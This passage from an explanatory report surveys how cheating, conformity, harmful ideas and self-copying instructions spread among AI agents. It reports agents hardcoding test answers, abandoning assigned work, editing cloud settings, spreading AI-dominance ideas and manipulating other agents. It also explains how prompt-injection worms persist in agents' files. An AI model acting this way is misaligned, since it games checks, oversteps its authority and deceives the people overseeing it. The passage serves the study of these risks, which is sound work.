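In more than 400 violations, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. Agents in other settings sometimes do, as one did in July when it noted that its peers were attacking Hugging Face. Vaid's agents often cited the record's acceptance. An agent's stated reasons can therefore reveal peer influence, but peers may also influence an agent that doesn't mention them.

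### How a peer's excuse becomes a team rule

Agents can also adopt a peer's justification. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the cheating teammate wrote that it had hardcoded the expected answer and that "everyone does it". Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Many turned "everyone does it" into a rule of their own group. One wrote in its reasoning that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although only one teammate had said anything like this.

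DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model most responsive to its teammate. It cheated in 78% of runs with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Each agent had a different task, so it couldn't copy a finished solution. But the message reported what the teammate had done and also named a method and offered an excuse, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the teammate's conduct alone.

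Ozer and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference between models. DeepSeek usually tried an honest solution first and had not settled on an approach when the message arrived, whereas Sol had already cheated. The honest example may have had a larger effect than the dishonest one partly because cheating was already so common that it could not rise much further.

### Going along with a majority

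To isolate agents' tendency to conform, an experimenter needs questions on which other agents' answers provide little useful evidence. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked nine models to choose between the opinions in each of 100 pairs. Some pairs were political, such as gun rights and gun control, and others were trivial, such as cats and dogs. Each agent saw a list of the opinions the others supported, then chose which to support. It saw no arguments and had no memory of earlier rounds.

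Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The strength of majority-following is β, and h is the model's own bias towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 90% of the others support B, m is −0.8 and the same agent chooses A only 8% of the time. A group that starts there will settle with about 94% supporting B, although it would have moved towards A from an even split. If h is 0.3 instead, the bias is strong enough to bring the group back to A. In general, a group can become stuck against its own bias only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

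√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β is 2 (artanh reverses tanh).

This condition held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In further simulations, the formula also correctly predicted which groups stayed stuck. One group kept an opinion even after the stubborn agents that had imposed it were gone.

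De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned" because it holds the opposite view from the one it would otherwise reach, but that view needn't be harmful. The agents only stated opinions, and their prompts contained little to guide them except other agents' answers, so they may have inferred that the task was to agree. An agent with instructions, a job to finish and a rule against the scheme has much more to weigh against what its peers are doing.

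There is some evidence that agents go along with other agents on questions with a right answer. The forum post *Frontier models cave to peer pressure* describes a study with 22,500 trials in which researchers told models that other named AIs had agreed on an answer that was in fact wrong. According to the post, models worked out the correct answer in their notes and then submitted the wrong one. Dolan (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the same tendency helps large groups of agents coordinate.

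### Misalignment contagion

Agents may also pick up a more general disposition from the agents they interact with. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had four models play more than 3,500 three-player games. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate with or betray one another. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores highest by betraying a cooperative partner, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation.

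Before and after each game, the players answered yes-or-no questions that measured 12 traits. Six were prosocial, such as agreeableness, and two were attitudes to risk. The other four were antisocial: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, willingness to manipulate people, and the belief that ends justify means. Chang and colleagues tracked a default player, whose instructions described it only as a competitive game player. It faced either two players with the same instructions or one benevolent player and one malicious one.

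The table averages the changes in the four antisocial traits, in percentage points. The two remedies are for games that included a malicious player.

| Model | Default players only | With a malicious player | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 33.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | 8.5 | −15.8 |
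| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial even without a malicious player, so competition must account for part of the change. Only the difference between the first two columns can be due to contagion from the malicious player, and the benevolent player may have reduced that difference. It is about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, but under 2 for the other models. The models differed in a similar way on prosocial traits. Llama's agreeableness fell by 17 points among default players and by 32 with a malicious one, while gpt-oss's did not fall in either case.

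Reminding the default player of its instructions made matters worse. Chang and colleagues argue that the instructions left out the model's good traits. The instructions also told the player that it was competitive, so repeating them may have reinforced that trait.

The proposed remedy, steering with implicit traits, first finds the traits on which a model scores above 85% before the game. At each turn, the system repeats the player's instructions and adds a statement expressing one or more of those traits, for instance that it is important to treat people with kindness. This did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. Llama still became more antisocial, but by 10 points instead of 35.

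The statements came from the same set of questions used to measure the traits, which makes the result less impressive. A model that has just read that kindness matters may agree with similar statements without behaving any better. The remedy also depends on the model having good traits to reinforce.

### What counts as spread

Showing that harmful conduct spread requires estimating how much would have occurred anyway. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 66.2% of agents with a cheating teammate cheated, compared with 62.9% of agents with a silent teammate. The teammate's message therefore accounts for only about one in twenty of the cases of cheating that followed it, or about one in five for DeepSeek. In Vaid's teams, where cheating rose from 4% to 94%, nearly all of the cheating depended on what agents saw in the record.

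In Vaid's largest experiment, both independent choices and influence led agents to cheat. Each of the 256 agents in a network saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the remaining 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But the planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, so most of the first agents to follow can't have copied it. Many had probably seen honest code fail and resorted to cheating independently.

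Some agents started cheating independently, but others seem to have been influenced by their neighbours. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random, so some of that gap could reflect circumstances that neighbours shared. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, which suggests the task can matter more than the network.

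Humans can also produce something that looks like spread among agents. Li (2026) studied the agent social network Moltbook and found that people had driven most of the viral stories about agents founding religions and turning against humanity.

When agents do influence each other, a team of copies of one model can change more abruptly, because the copies tend to give in at the same point. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating among GPT-5.6 Luna agents from 44% to 96%. Nearly all the agents in a team of Lunas would therefore cheat after one example, while a team that also included Terra and Opus 5.5 would probably split between agents that cheat and agents that don't.

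The agents, nearly all copies of one model, could therefore have rushed to attack Hugging Face because of the group's influence or because they learned of a method that worked. To measure the group's influence, OpenAI could give the same method to similar agents working alone, as a note in their own files, and count how many use it. If nearly all of them did, separating the agents would only stop them from sharing such methods, and OpenAI would have to change how the model responds when it discovers one itself.

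## How instructions copy themselves from agent to agent

Agents in Vaid's teams cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, but the record didn't include an instruction to show it to anyone else. A self-propagating instruction includes a request to pass the same text on, so one message can travel through many agents without further effort from its author. Security researchers often call such text a worm, after the programs that copy themselves between computers.

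### How a reader becomes a sender

The infected invoice from the flour example spreads in four steps. First, it enters the context of the bakery's agent, which has to read invoices to pay them. The agent then treats one line of it as an instruction, or as a goal worth adopting, even though the line didn't come from its principal. Next, the agent writes the line into an outgoing message or into a file it will read later. Finally, another agent reads the message, and the steps repeat. An agent can pass the line on until its session ends, or even weeks later if it saved the line to a file.

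Unlike a recruiter, a carrier would stop spreading the instruction if someone deleted the text from its context and files. It may still choose whom to write to, if the instruction is to pick somebody. Copied text can't respond to a refusal as a recruiter can, but it can spread even if no agent in the chain wants the scheme to succeed.

Researchers first demonstrated in 2024 that instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a worm called Morris-II spread between email assistants in a laboratory test using 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, though nobody has observed it on public email systems. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, then showed that such text could spread between agents working on the same job. In their simulation of a town where 50 agents talked in random pairs,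 an infection that began with one agent reached all 50 in about 11 turns. This happened only when the text also made agents more likely to retrieve it from memory; otherwise, the infection soon died out. Later experiments used agents that run continuously and keep files. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), text spread through three agents on each of three platforms with no human action after the first message. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that about 23% of attempts failed at the step where the text had to enter an agent's instruction file, often because the agent refused to change the file. Once the text was in the file, no agent removed it.

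### An idea spreads through a coding team

The most detailed study is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which uses that name for ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. The researchers optimised their texts for spreading, so the results show how far a text can spread when someone works at it, but not how often this happens by itself.

In the first experiment, six coding agents worked on one project for 30 turns each. They took jobs from a shared queue and could message one another privately. The researchers infected one agent by putting an idea and a drive to spread it in the agent's instructions, and gave it no ability except sending messages. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate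 the world. At the end, a model read the notes each agent had saved, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the idea.

Concern for AI welfare spread with every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to record it. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

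The ideas changed what agents did as well as what they wrote. One team of Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email access. Some Gemini agents that had adopted the idea of AI dominance stopped their assigned work and wrote scripts to keep the message in shared files. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud service it ran on.

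Agents that had picked up a harmful idea from a teammate also discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't. When they planned how to convert a particular teammate, they were recruiting rather than just passing on text.

The network's layout made a large difference. In a second layout, the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach the other four. That teammate usually failed to pass the idea on, so few agents adopted it. Much of the spread in the open layout had therefore come from the first agent messaging everyone directly. But the researchers had optimised the texts for the open layout, so a text designed for the second one might have spread further.

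### A chain of agents that forget

To spread widely, a text has to survive many hops (transmissions from one agent to the next) and the loss of context between sessions. The second experiment tested this with pairs of agents, each on its own virtual computer. An infected agent exchanged messages with a new one, each taking up to ten turns. The researchers then wiped the new agent's context. If the agent's files still contained the text and seemed likely to make the agent spread it, they paired the agent with other new ones.

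Each agent had a memory file and a "soul" file that described the agent's character and goals. The agent could edit the soul file, which the software added to the model's instructions in every session. This arrangement comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents.

Most of the tests used texts that told agents to take one of four actions: create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete files from a user's home folder, or run a script from an unknown source. All four texts spread among agents running Haiku 4.5 and among those running Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant.

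| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass the text on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file, placed there by the researchers (first agent) | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Soul file, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

At these rates, an agent with the text in its soul file would need to meet about two new agents, on average, to infect one. An agent with the text in another file would need to meet about six. Most of the gap arose because agents with the text in another file often missed or ignored it in the next session. When they did try to pass it on, they succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 71% for agents with it in their soul file.

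Agents chose where to save the text, so the table may overstate the effect of the file. A half-convinced agent might have picked a less important file, and would have been less likely to spread the text whichever file it chose. Even so, the software loads the main file in every session, so an instruction there is hard to overlook, and preventing agents from editing that file would probably slow the spread.

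### How the message changes

The action texts mostly kept their content because agents copied them word for word. Ideas were more likely to change as agents retold them. One text began as an appeal for AI rights, but after several hops it retained only the practice of treating the next agent as a mind. Another began by promoting American dominance and ended as a reminder that the agents depended on Linux and a common type of processor. Both still spread about as well as before, so a chain can continue after the text has lost its author's purpose.

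Changes can also stop a chain. In *AgentWorm*, a gradual shift in meaning limited one type of chain to three hops on average.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for signs of natural selection. They ran the four action texts for 20 hops, and altered versions of some of them survived. In a fresh test, some of these versions infected new agents more often than the originals, although nobody had designed the changes. The researchers deleted every file except the soul file between sessions, so a text in a real network might change differently.

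### Which agents resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chain experiment. Even when the researchers put a text directly into its soul file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its soul file was blank.

GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5, although neither had adopted the belief in AI dominance in the coding team. A model that rejects an extreme belief may therefore still follow an instruction that looks like routine maintenance. More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant either. Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that infections failed more often with GPT-3.5 than with the stronger GPT-4o, largely because GPT-3.5 made mistakes in carrying out the attack.

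An agent's existing instructions also affected how susceptible it was. Agents with blank soul files were more susceptible than those with OpenClaw's default. Having a job reduced the spread, but mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and didn't pass the text on. A strong personality gave no protection. One agent playing a pirate ran the unknown script, saved the text and promised to carry it "through any storm to come".

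Agents became more suspicious when the researchers told them they were meeting on an agent network. This suggests that the same text could spread more easily in a company's internal channel, where agents expect to trust one another, than on a public site.

### Two reasons the danger is limited

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. None of the harmful ideologies spread among Haiku agents in the chain, and the researchers failed to make a text that got Haiku agents to leak secrets and pass the text on. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives some protection because every agent in a chain has to accept the text. If each agent has a 90% chance of accepting and forwarding it, the text has a 59% chance of getting through a single chain of five agents, compared with 3% if each agent's chance is 50%.

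This protection depends on the agent recognising the harm. Deleting a user's files is plainly harmful, but that text spread because it presented the deletion as helpful. Agents responded to the description of the action, which is controlled by whoever writes the text.

Second, a short warning made agents almost immune. The researchers added a paragraph to the default soul file warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and instructing agents to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. With this paragraph in place, none of the action texts spread. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded an infected agent that had never received the warning to clean up its own soul file.

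Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning. They optimised new texts against warned Haiku agents for 15 rounds and tested more than 150 texts, but none spread beyond one hop. A few agents performed the action but refused to pass the text on.

The warning probably works so well because every text that spread contained an explicit request to pass it on, which made the text easy to recognise. The warning might be less effective against influence that spreads without such a request. The researchers ran this test on only one model and didn't use the more sophisticated techniques that make models ignore their instructions. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

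### Influence without a visible message

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, found one such form of influence. Researchers don't fully understand why, but telling a model to love a particular three-digit number can make it more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. The team gave the first of six agents such a number and told it to share its enthusiasm. Each agent then wrote to the next. The team discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up less than 1% of the total.

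The preference for the animal spread anyway, but it weakened along the chain. For lions, the first agent was on average about 20 times as likely to name the animal with the chosen numbers as with random ones. The sixth agent was only twice as likely. The comparison with random numbers matters because talking about any number changed the agents' answers. By the end of the chain, the researchers could detect a reliable difference for only three of the ten animals.

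The researchers also tested whether numbers could make agents less truthful. In a chain of three agents, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed between the best and worst numbers by 1.8 percentage points for the first agent and 1.3 for the third. These are small effects in small open models, and a number that affects one model may not affect another. A monitor reading the messages would see only enthusiasm for a number, but there is no evidence yet that anyone could spread a scheme this way.

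### Tests on running networks

Agents that have worked for weeks have more history and more contacts than those in a new experiment. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted on forums, traded goods and sent private messages. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so the agents could act without a human.

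The researchers sent one agent a message that led it to disclose its principal's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the message. All six agents in the test group did the same. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The loop used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals. The test involved only one message and six agents, so it shows that such a loop can occur on a running network but doesn't measure how often an attempt would succeed.

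In another test, an attacker got one agent to post a false accusation and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. Most of the 42 joined without any contact from the attacker. They added to the story in their own words, so a search for copied text would have missed much of the spread.

Resistance spread in a similar way. After the attacks prompted discussion on the platform, one agent's manifesto about privacy became one of the most popular posts. Other agents then borrowed its wording to turn down the kinds of attack that had previously succeeded.

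*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which 20 invited researchers tried to break a small group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts and a shared chat server. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied each time after the researcher reworded the instructions. It removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

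Ash also shared the constitution with another agent and explained what it meant, though the researcher hadn't told it to. *Mind Viruses* warns agents to look for a request to pass something on, but the constitution contained none. However, sharing a link exposes the next agent to the instructions but doesn't show that the agent followed them.

In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner asked it to spread a false and defamatory warning about an emergency. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and people began asking about the message within minutes. By contrast, an agent refused to broadcast a disguised worm after decoding the hidden text and recognising the attempt to steal data. It refused again when the researcher put the worm's instructions in an image.

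Agents also passed on useful knowledge. One taught another how to download research papers when a website blocked it, and the second agent succeeded after trying the first agent's suggestions. An operator who stopped agents from sharing any instructions would also lose this kind of help.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, provides the largest record of agents interacting in public. Tran (2026) reports in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the site had more than 1.5 million registered accounts about two weeks after its launch. About 17,000 people controlled these accounts, an average of 88 each. Weak identity checks made it hard to tell whether an account belonged to an agent, a script or a person.

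An assessment that Tran cites found 506 prompt injections, or attempts to plant instructions, in the first 72 hours. She adds that researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to a single malicious actor, so the total is a poor measure of how many people or agents were trying.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, running to 18 March 2026, for texts that had spread from agent to agent. They first removed a spam campaign that made up about half of the posts, then used keywords to narrow the rest to about 35,000. A model classified about 2,000 of these, by roughly 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for later posts that repeated or resembled each attempt.

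In almost every case, one account or a small group had written most of the posts. The clearest example was an invitation to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation in future posts. Seven accounts, posting at the same regular intervals, produced the great majority of the messages. Some other agents followed the instructions, but the posts soon dwindled to nothing once the seven stopped. New agents had picked up the text from the original accounts, but there was no sign that others had picked it up from those new agents.

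The one partial exception was a campaign for a joke religion called Crustafarianism. Other agents briefly kept posting about it after its main promoter slowed down. But the religion was famous among people online, some of whom may have told their agents to take part. Agents other than the main promoter made fewer than ten posts containing its installation instructions.

The search could have missed texts that spread through private messages or that agents saved but never posted. But its result is consistent with the researchers' experiment in a simulated version of Moltbook, where they couldn't get text alone to spread past the first agent. It also fits Li's finding that people had driven most of the site's viral stories.

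On an open site, an attacker has little need for text that copies itself, because a few automated accounts can show everyone the same message. Inside a company, an outsider may be able to reach only the agent that reads incoming email, while a different agent has access to the payment system. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect self-copying text to be more useful to attackers inside a company, because it could spread from the email agent to the payment agent.

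## When recruitment dies out and when it takes over a population

The invitation on Moltbook faded once seven accounts stopped posting it, because the agents that had repeated it brought in hardly anyone else. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new recruits that each recruit brings in. If R stays below 1, each generation of recruits is on average smaller than the last, and the scheme dies out. If R is above 1, the scheme can grow until it runs short of targets, though it often fails before that.

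### A chain of recruits

In the simplest model, every recruit makes the same number of approaches with the same chance of success. With eight approaches and a 10% chance, R is 8 × 0.10 = 0.8. The founder brings in 0.8 agents on average, those agents bring in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them, and so on. Counting the founder, the average chain contains

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

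About 43% of founders recruit nobody (0.9 to the eighth power), while a few start chains much longer than five. The average chain length rises steeply as R approaches 1. Increasing the success rate from 10% to 12% raises R to 0.96 and the average chain length to 25.

Many short chains can still add up to a large group. With an R of about 0.80, chains should average about five people each, so the 845 chains of MIT's balloon team should contain roughly 4,200 people, which is close to the actual total.

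If 15% of approaches succeed, R is 1.2 and the average chain no longer has a limit. Any particular chain may still fail. Assume that the number of recruits each agent brings in follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of events that have many chances to happen but are individually unlikely. Let q be the probability that a chain eventually dies out. This happens only if the chains started by each of the founder's recruits also die out, which has probability qᵏ for a founder with k recruits. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

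q = e^(−1.2(1 − q))

This equation can be solved by repeated substitution, starting with q = 0 on the right-hand side. The first three results are 0.30, 0.43 and 0.51, which are the chances that the chain ends within one, two and three generations. The results converge to 0.69, so the chain dies out about 69% of the time even though R is above 1. With ten independent founders, all ten chains would die out only about 2% of the time.

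A similar calculation gives the size of a chain that survives. Let z be the share of a large population that eventually joins, and assume that any agent is equally likely to approach any other. Each recruit makes 1.2 approaches that would win over an agent that hadn't already joined. Over the whole episode, the average agent therefore receives 1.2z such approaches. It stays out only if it receives none, so

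1 − z = e^(−1.2z)

The solution is z = 0.31. This equation is the first one with z in place of 1 − q, so 31% is both the chance that the scheme takes off and the share of the population it reaches if it does. With an R of 2, both figures would be about 80%.

The scheme stops at 31% because recruits increasingly approach agents that have already joined. Once a sixth of the population has joined, each recruit brings in only 1.2 × 5/6 = 1 newcomer, so the number of new recruits stops growing. The recruits already at work then raise the total from 17% to 31%.

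R is an average, so populations with the same R can face very different risks. If one agent in ten makes 80 approaches and the rest make none, R is still 1.2, but a chain started by a randomly chosen agent now dies out about 97% of the time, because most agents never approach anyone. The few chains that survive still reach about 31% of the population.

Anything that increases recruiting effort or success raises R, and rewards for recruiting can do this. Text that agents copied into their main files had a 55% infection rate, which would give an R of 1.1 if each infected agent had only two meetings.

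### How the network changes the threshold

Agents in a real organisation don't all have the same number of contacts. Suppose one agent in ten has 20 contacts and the others have two, for an average of 3.8. Among 100 such agents, the ten well-connected ones account for 200 of the 380 contacts, so a scheme that spreads along a random link reaches one of them more than half the time. The average recruit has about 10.5 contacts besides its recruiter. At a 10% success rate, R is about 1.05, compared with 0.38 if calculated from the average number of contacts.

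The largest eigenvalue of a contact network summarises how the network's layout affects spread. It is the factor by which a behaviour would multiply each round, in the long run, if every active agent passed it to all its contacts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the factor becomes p times the eigenvalue, and the behaviour can sustain itself only if the result is above 1.

In one example network, a coordinator is linked to nine workers, who have no links to one another. Each agent drops the behaviour after one round but can take it up again. An active coordinator activates each worker with probability p, and each active worker reactivates the coordinator with the same probability. One active coordinator therefore leads to an average of 9p² reactivations two rounds later. That is above 1 only if p is above 1/3, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 3. In a ring of ten agents, each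 with two neighbours, the eigenvalue is 2 and the threshold is 1/2. The coordinator's network sustains the behaviour more easily than the ring, despite having one fewer link, because all its links meet at one agent.

This threshold suits behaviour that agents can drop and resume, for instance because their context is wiped between sessions. It overstates the danger when recruits join for good, because a worker can't enlarge the scheme by recruiting a coordinator who is already in it.

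### Behaviour that needs several endorsers

So far, each recruitment attempt has had the same chance of success, however many agents had already joined. But some agents may join only after several others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one companion instead needs two, the riot stops at one person, even though the crowds differ by only one person's threshold.

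Copies of one model are likely to have similar thresholds for joining in. If every agent needs to see ten others take part, a scheme with nine committed agents won't spread, but adding a tenth would bring in everyone else. Real thresholds seem to depend on the model and the behaviour. Nearly all of Vaid's GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated after one accepted cheat, while Laurmaa's finance agent broke its rule in nearly every run once eight teammates had changed their positions.

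The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called behaviour that needs more than one source to spread a complex contagion. In 2007 they argued that it spreads best through networks that slow a simple infection. A ring of 1,000 agents, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, can illustrate why. This network is clustered, meaning that an agent's contacts tend to be linked to each other.

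If agents adopt a behaviour after seeing two contacts do so, two adjacent adopters are enough to convert the whole ring. The next agent is linked to both of them and adopts, then the agent after that sees two adopters, and so on. This is slow, taking 499 rounds. If the same agents had four random contacts each, the two original adopters would have less than a 2% chance of sharing a contact, so the behaviour would almost certainly not spread.

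A simple infection that always succeeds instead spreads faster in the random network, where it reaches most agents within about seven rounds. In the ring, many attempts go to agents that are already infected, and in one case it takes 250 rounds to reach everyone. An organisation that divides its agents into tight teams would therefore slow the spread of copied text, but it might make it easier for a scheme that needs several endorsers to take hold within a team.

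### How large a committed minority has to be

A new behaviour often has to displace an old one. Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can turn the whole population to their behaviour. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) measured it with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few encounters and didn't know they belonged to a larger population.

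Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on one within about 15 rounds, except for groups running the oldest model. Groups could also develop a preference that their members individually lacked. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose Q and M about equally often before their first encounter, but all 40 groups settled on M. The preference came from how agents responded to mixed experience. After failing to match once with Q and once with M, they leaned towards M.

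The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

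Similar experiments with people found a critical mass of about 25%. For the agents, it ranged from zero to a clear majority, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Each figure for the agents comes from only three to ten runs. For most models, a group had 30 rounds to succeed, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

Critics objected that models might have learned about such games from their training data, and the researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The original experiments partly answer the objection, because groups still developed shared preferences when random strings of characters replaced the letters. The answer is only partial because a model could still have recognised the game, even though it could not have recognised the strings.

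A more serious limit is that the letters were equally good and agents earned points only by matching. An agent invited into a scheme may have instructions against it and may gain nothing by doing what others do, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how many recruiters a real scheme would need. The random pairing is also artificial. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) finds that network structure and agents' movement through the network affect tipping too.

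### Changing a convention in two steps

A group that can't impose its behaviour directly may be able to do so by way of another behaviour. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with eight words for emotions, such as "joy" and "fear". They recorded how likely each of four open models was to choose each word after every possible short history of encounters. From these probabilities, they calculated what a very large population would do. In simulations, the critical mass approached the calculated value as the population grew.

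The threshold often depended on the direction of the change. In a population running a DeepSeek model, committed agents could replace "sadness" with "joy" when they made up 3% of the population, but the reverse took more than 63%. The population switched from "trust" to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no number of them could make it switch back.

Because of these differences, replacing one word with another can take a smaller group if the population first adopts an intermediate word. Suppose replacing A with B takes 40% of the population, but replacing A with C takes 15% and replacing C with B takes 20%. A single group of 20% could make both changes in turn. Even if a different group made each change, the two would need only 35% in total. Flint and colleagues found detours like this that avoided the need for a majority, and others that led to words no group could establish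 directly. But such detours were uncommon. Fewer than 10% of those with one intermediate word needed a smaller total than the direct change, and a few words served as the intermediate in many of them.

A committed group can also switch before the intermediate word has won. In a population running Alibaba's Qwen with three words available, replacing "sadness" with "fear" directly required a committed group of 17% of agents. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise", which unsettled the existing agreement, and then switching to "fear". If the group switched too early, "sadness" recovered, and if it switched too late, "surprise" took over. This tactic worked for fewer than one in five word changes.

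A group would therefore need to know the thresholds and time its moves well. An attacker could work out the thresholds for an open model, as the researchers did, but this would be much harder for a mixed population whose members had different instructions.

The July agents moved from asking for help to studying the scorer and then to attacking a company. This resembles a series of intermediate steps, though there is no sign that any agent planned the sequence. Each step also seemed likely to get the agents something they wanted, whereas every word in the experiment earned the same reward.

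### One agent that never changes its mind

In a discussion, agents can shift their views gradually instead of switching between fixed options. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, in which each agent repeatedly averages its starting view, its current view and the views of its peers. Once the discussion settles, an agent's view is

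b = (1 − ψ)s + ψm

where s is its starting view, m is the weighted average of its peers' views, and ψ is its susceptibility to them, from 0 to 1.

If the other agents have no lasting attachment to their starting views, ψ is 1 and a single agent that never changes its view eventually brings all the others to that view. This happens even if the agent has little influence over them, because they keep adjusting and can settle only on its view.

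When agents do hold on to their starting views, the attacker's position in the network matters. Suppose a group has ten agents, one of them a stubborn attacker, and ψ is 2/3 for the other nine. If the attacker is at the centre and the others hear only from it, each ends up with a view that is one-third its own starting view and two-thirds the attacker's. The attacker's view then makes up 70% of the group's average, counting the attacker itself. If all ten talk to one another and each of the others gives the attacker a ninth of its attention, the attacker's share falls to 26%. If only an honest coordinator hears the attacker, and gives it a ninth of its attention, the share is 18%.

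In a group of 100 where agents give all their contacts equal attention, those shares become 67%, 3% and 2%. A larger group is therefore less vulnerable to an ordinary participant, but almost as vulnerable to the agent through which all messages pass.

Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matched discussions among language-model agents, which usually settled within ten rounds. In the idw press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of a network of agents from several providers, where one provider sets up its agent to steer the group's decision.

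A lone stubborn agent can win in this model because agents average their views, so each encounter with it shifts them slightly and the shifts add up. It usually fails in the naming game, where an agent has to choose one letter or the other. Agents there remember only their recent encounters, most of which favor the majority's choice, so they soon forget one with a lone dissenter. Joining a scheme is more like choosing a letter, although an agent's doubts may weaken gradually before it decides.

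### Why the July growth fits these models poorly

Growth on the July message board slowed after three hours, though at first it had looked like the growth of a scheme with a high R. By METR's count, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message, so the number had doubled about every half hour. By the end of the sixth hour, 76 agents had posted, compared with the about 2,800 that would have posted at the earlier pace.

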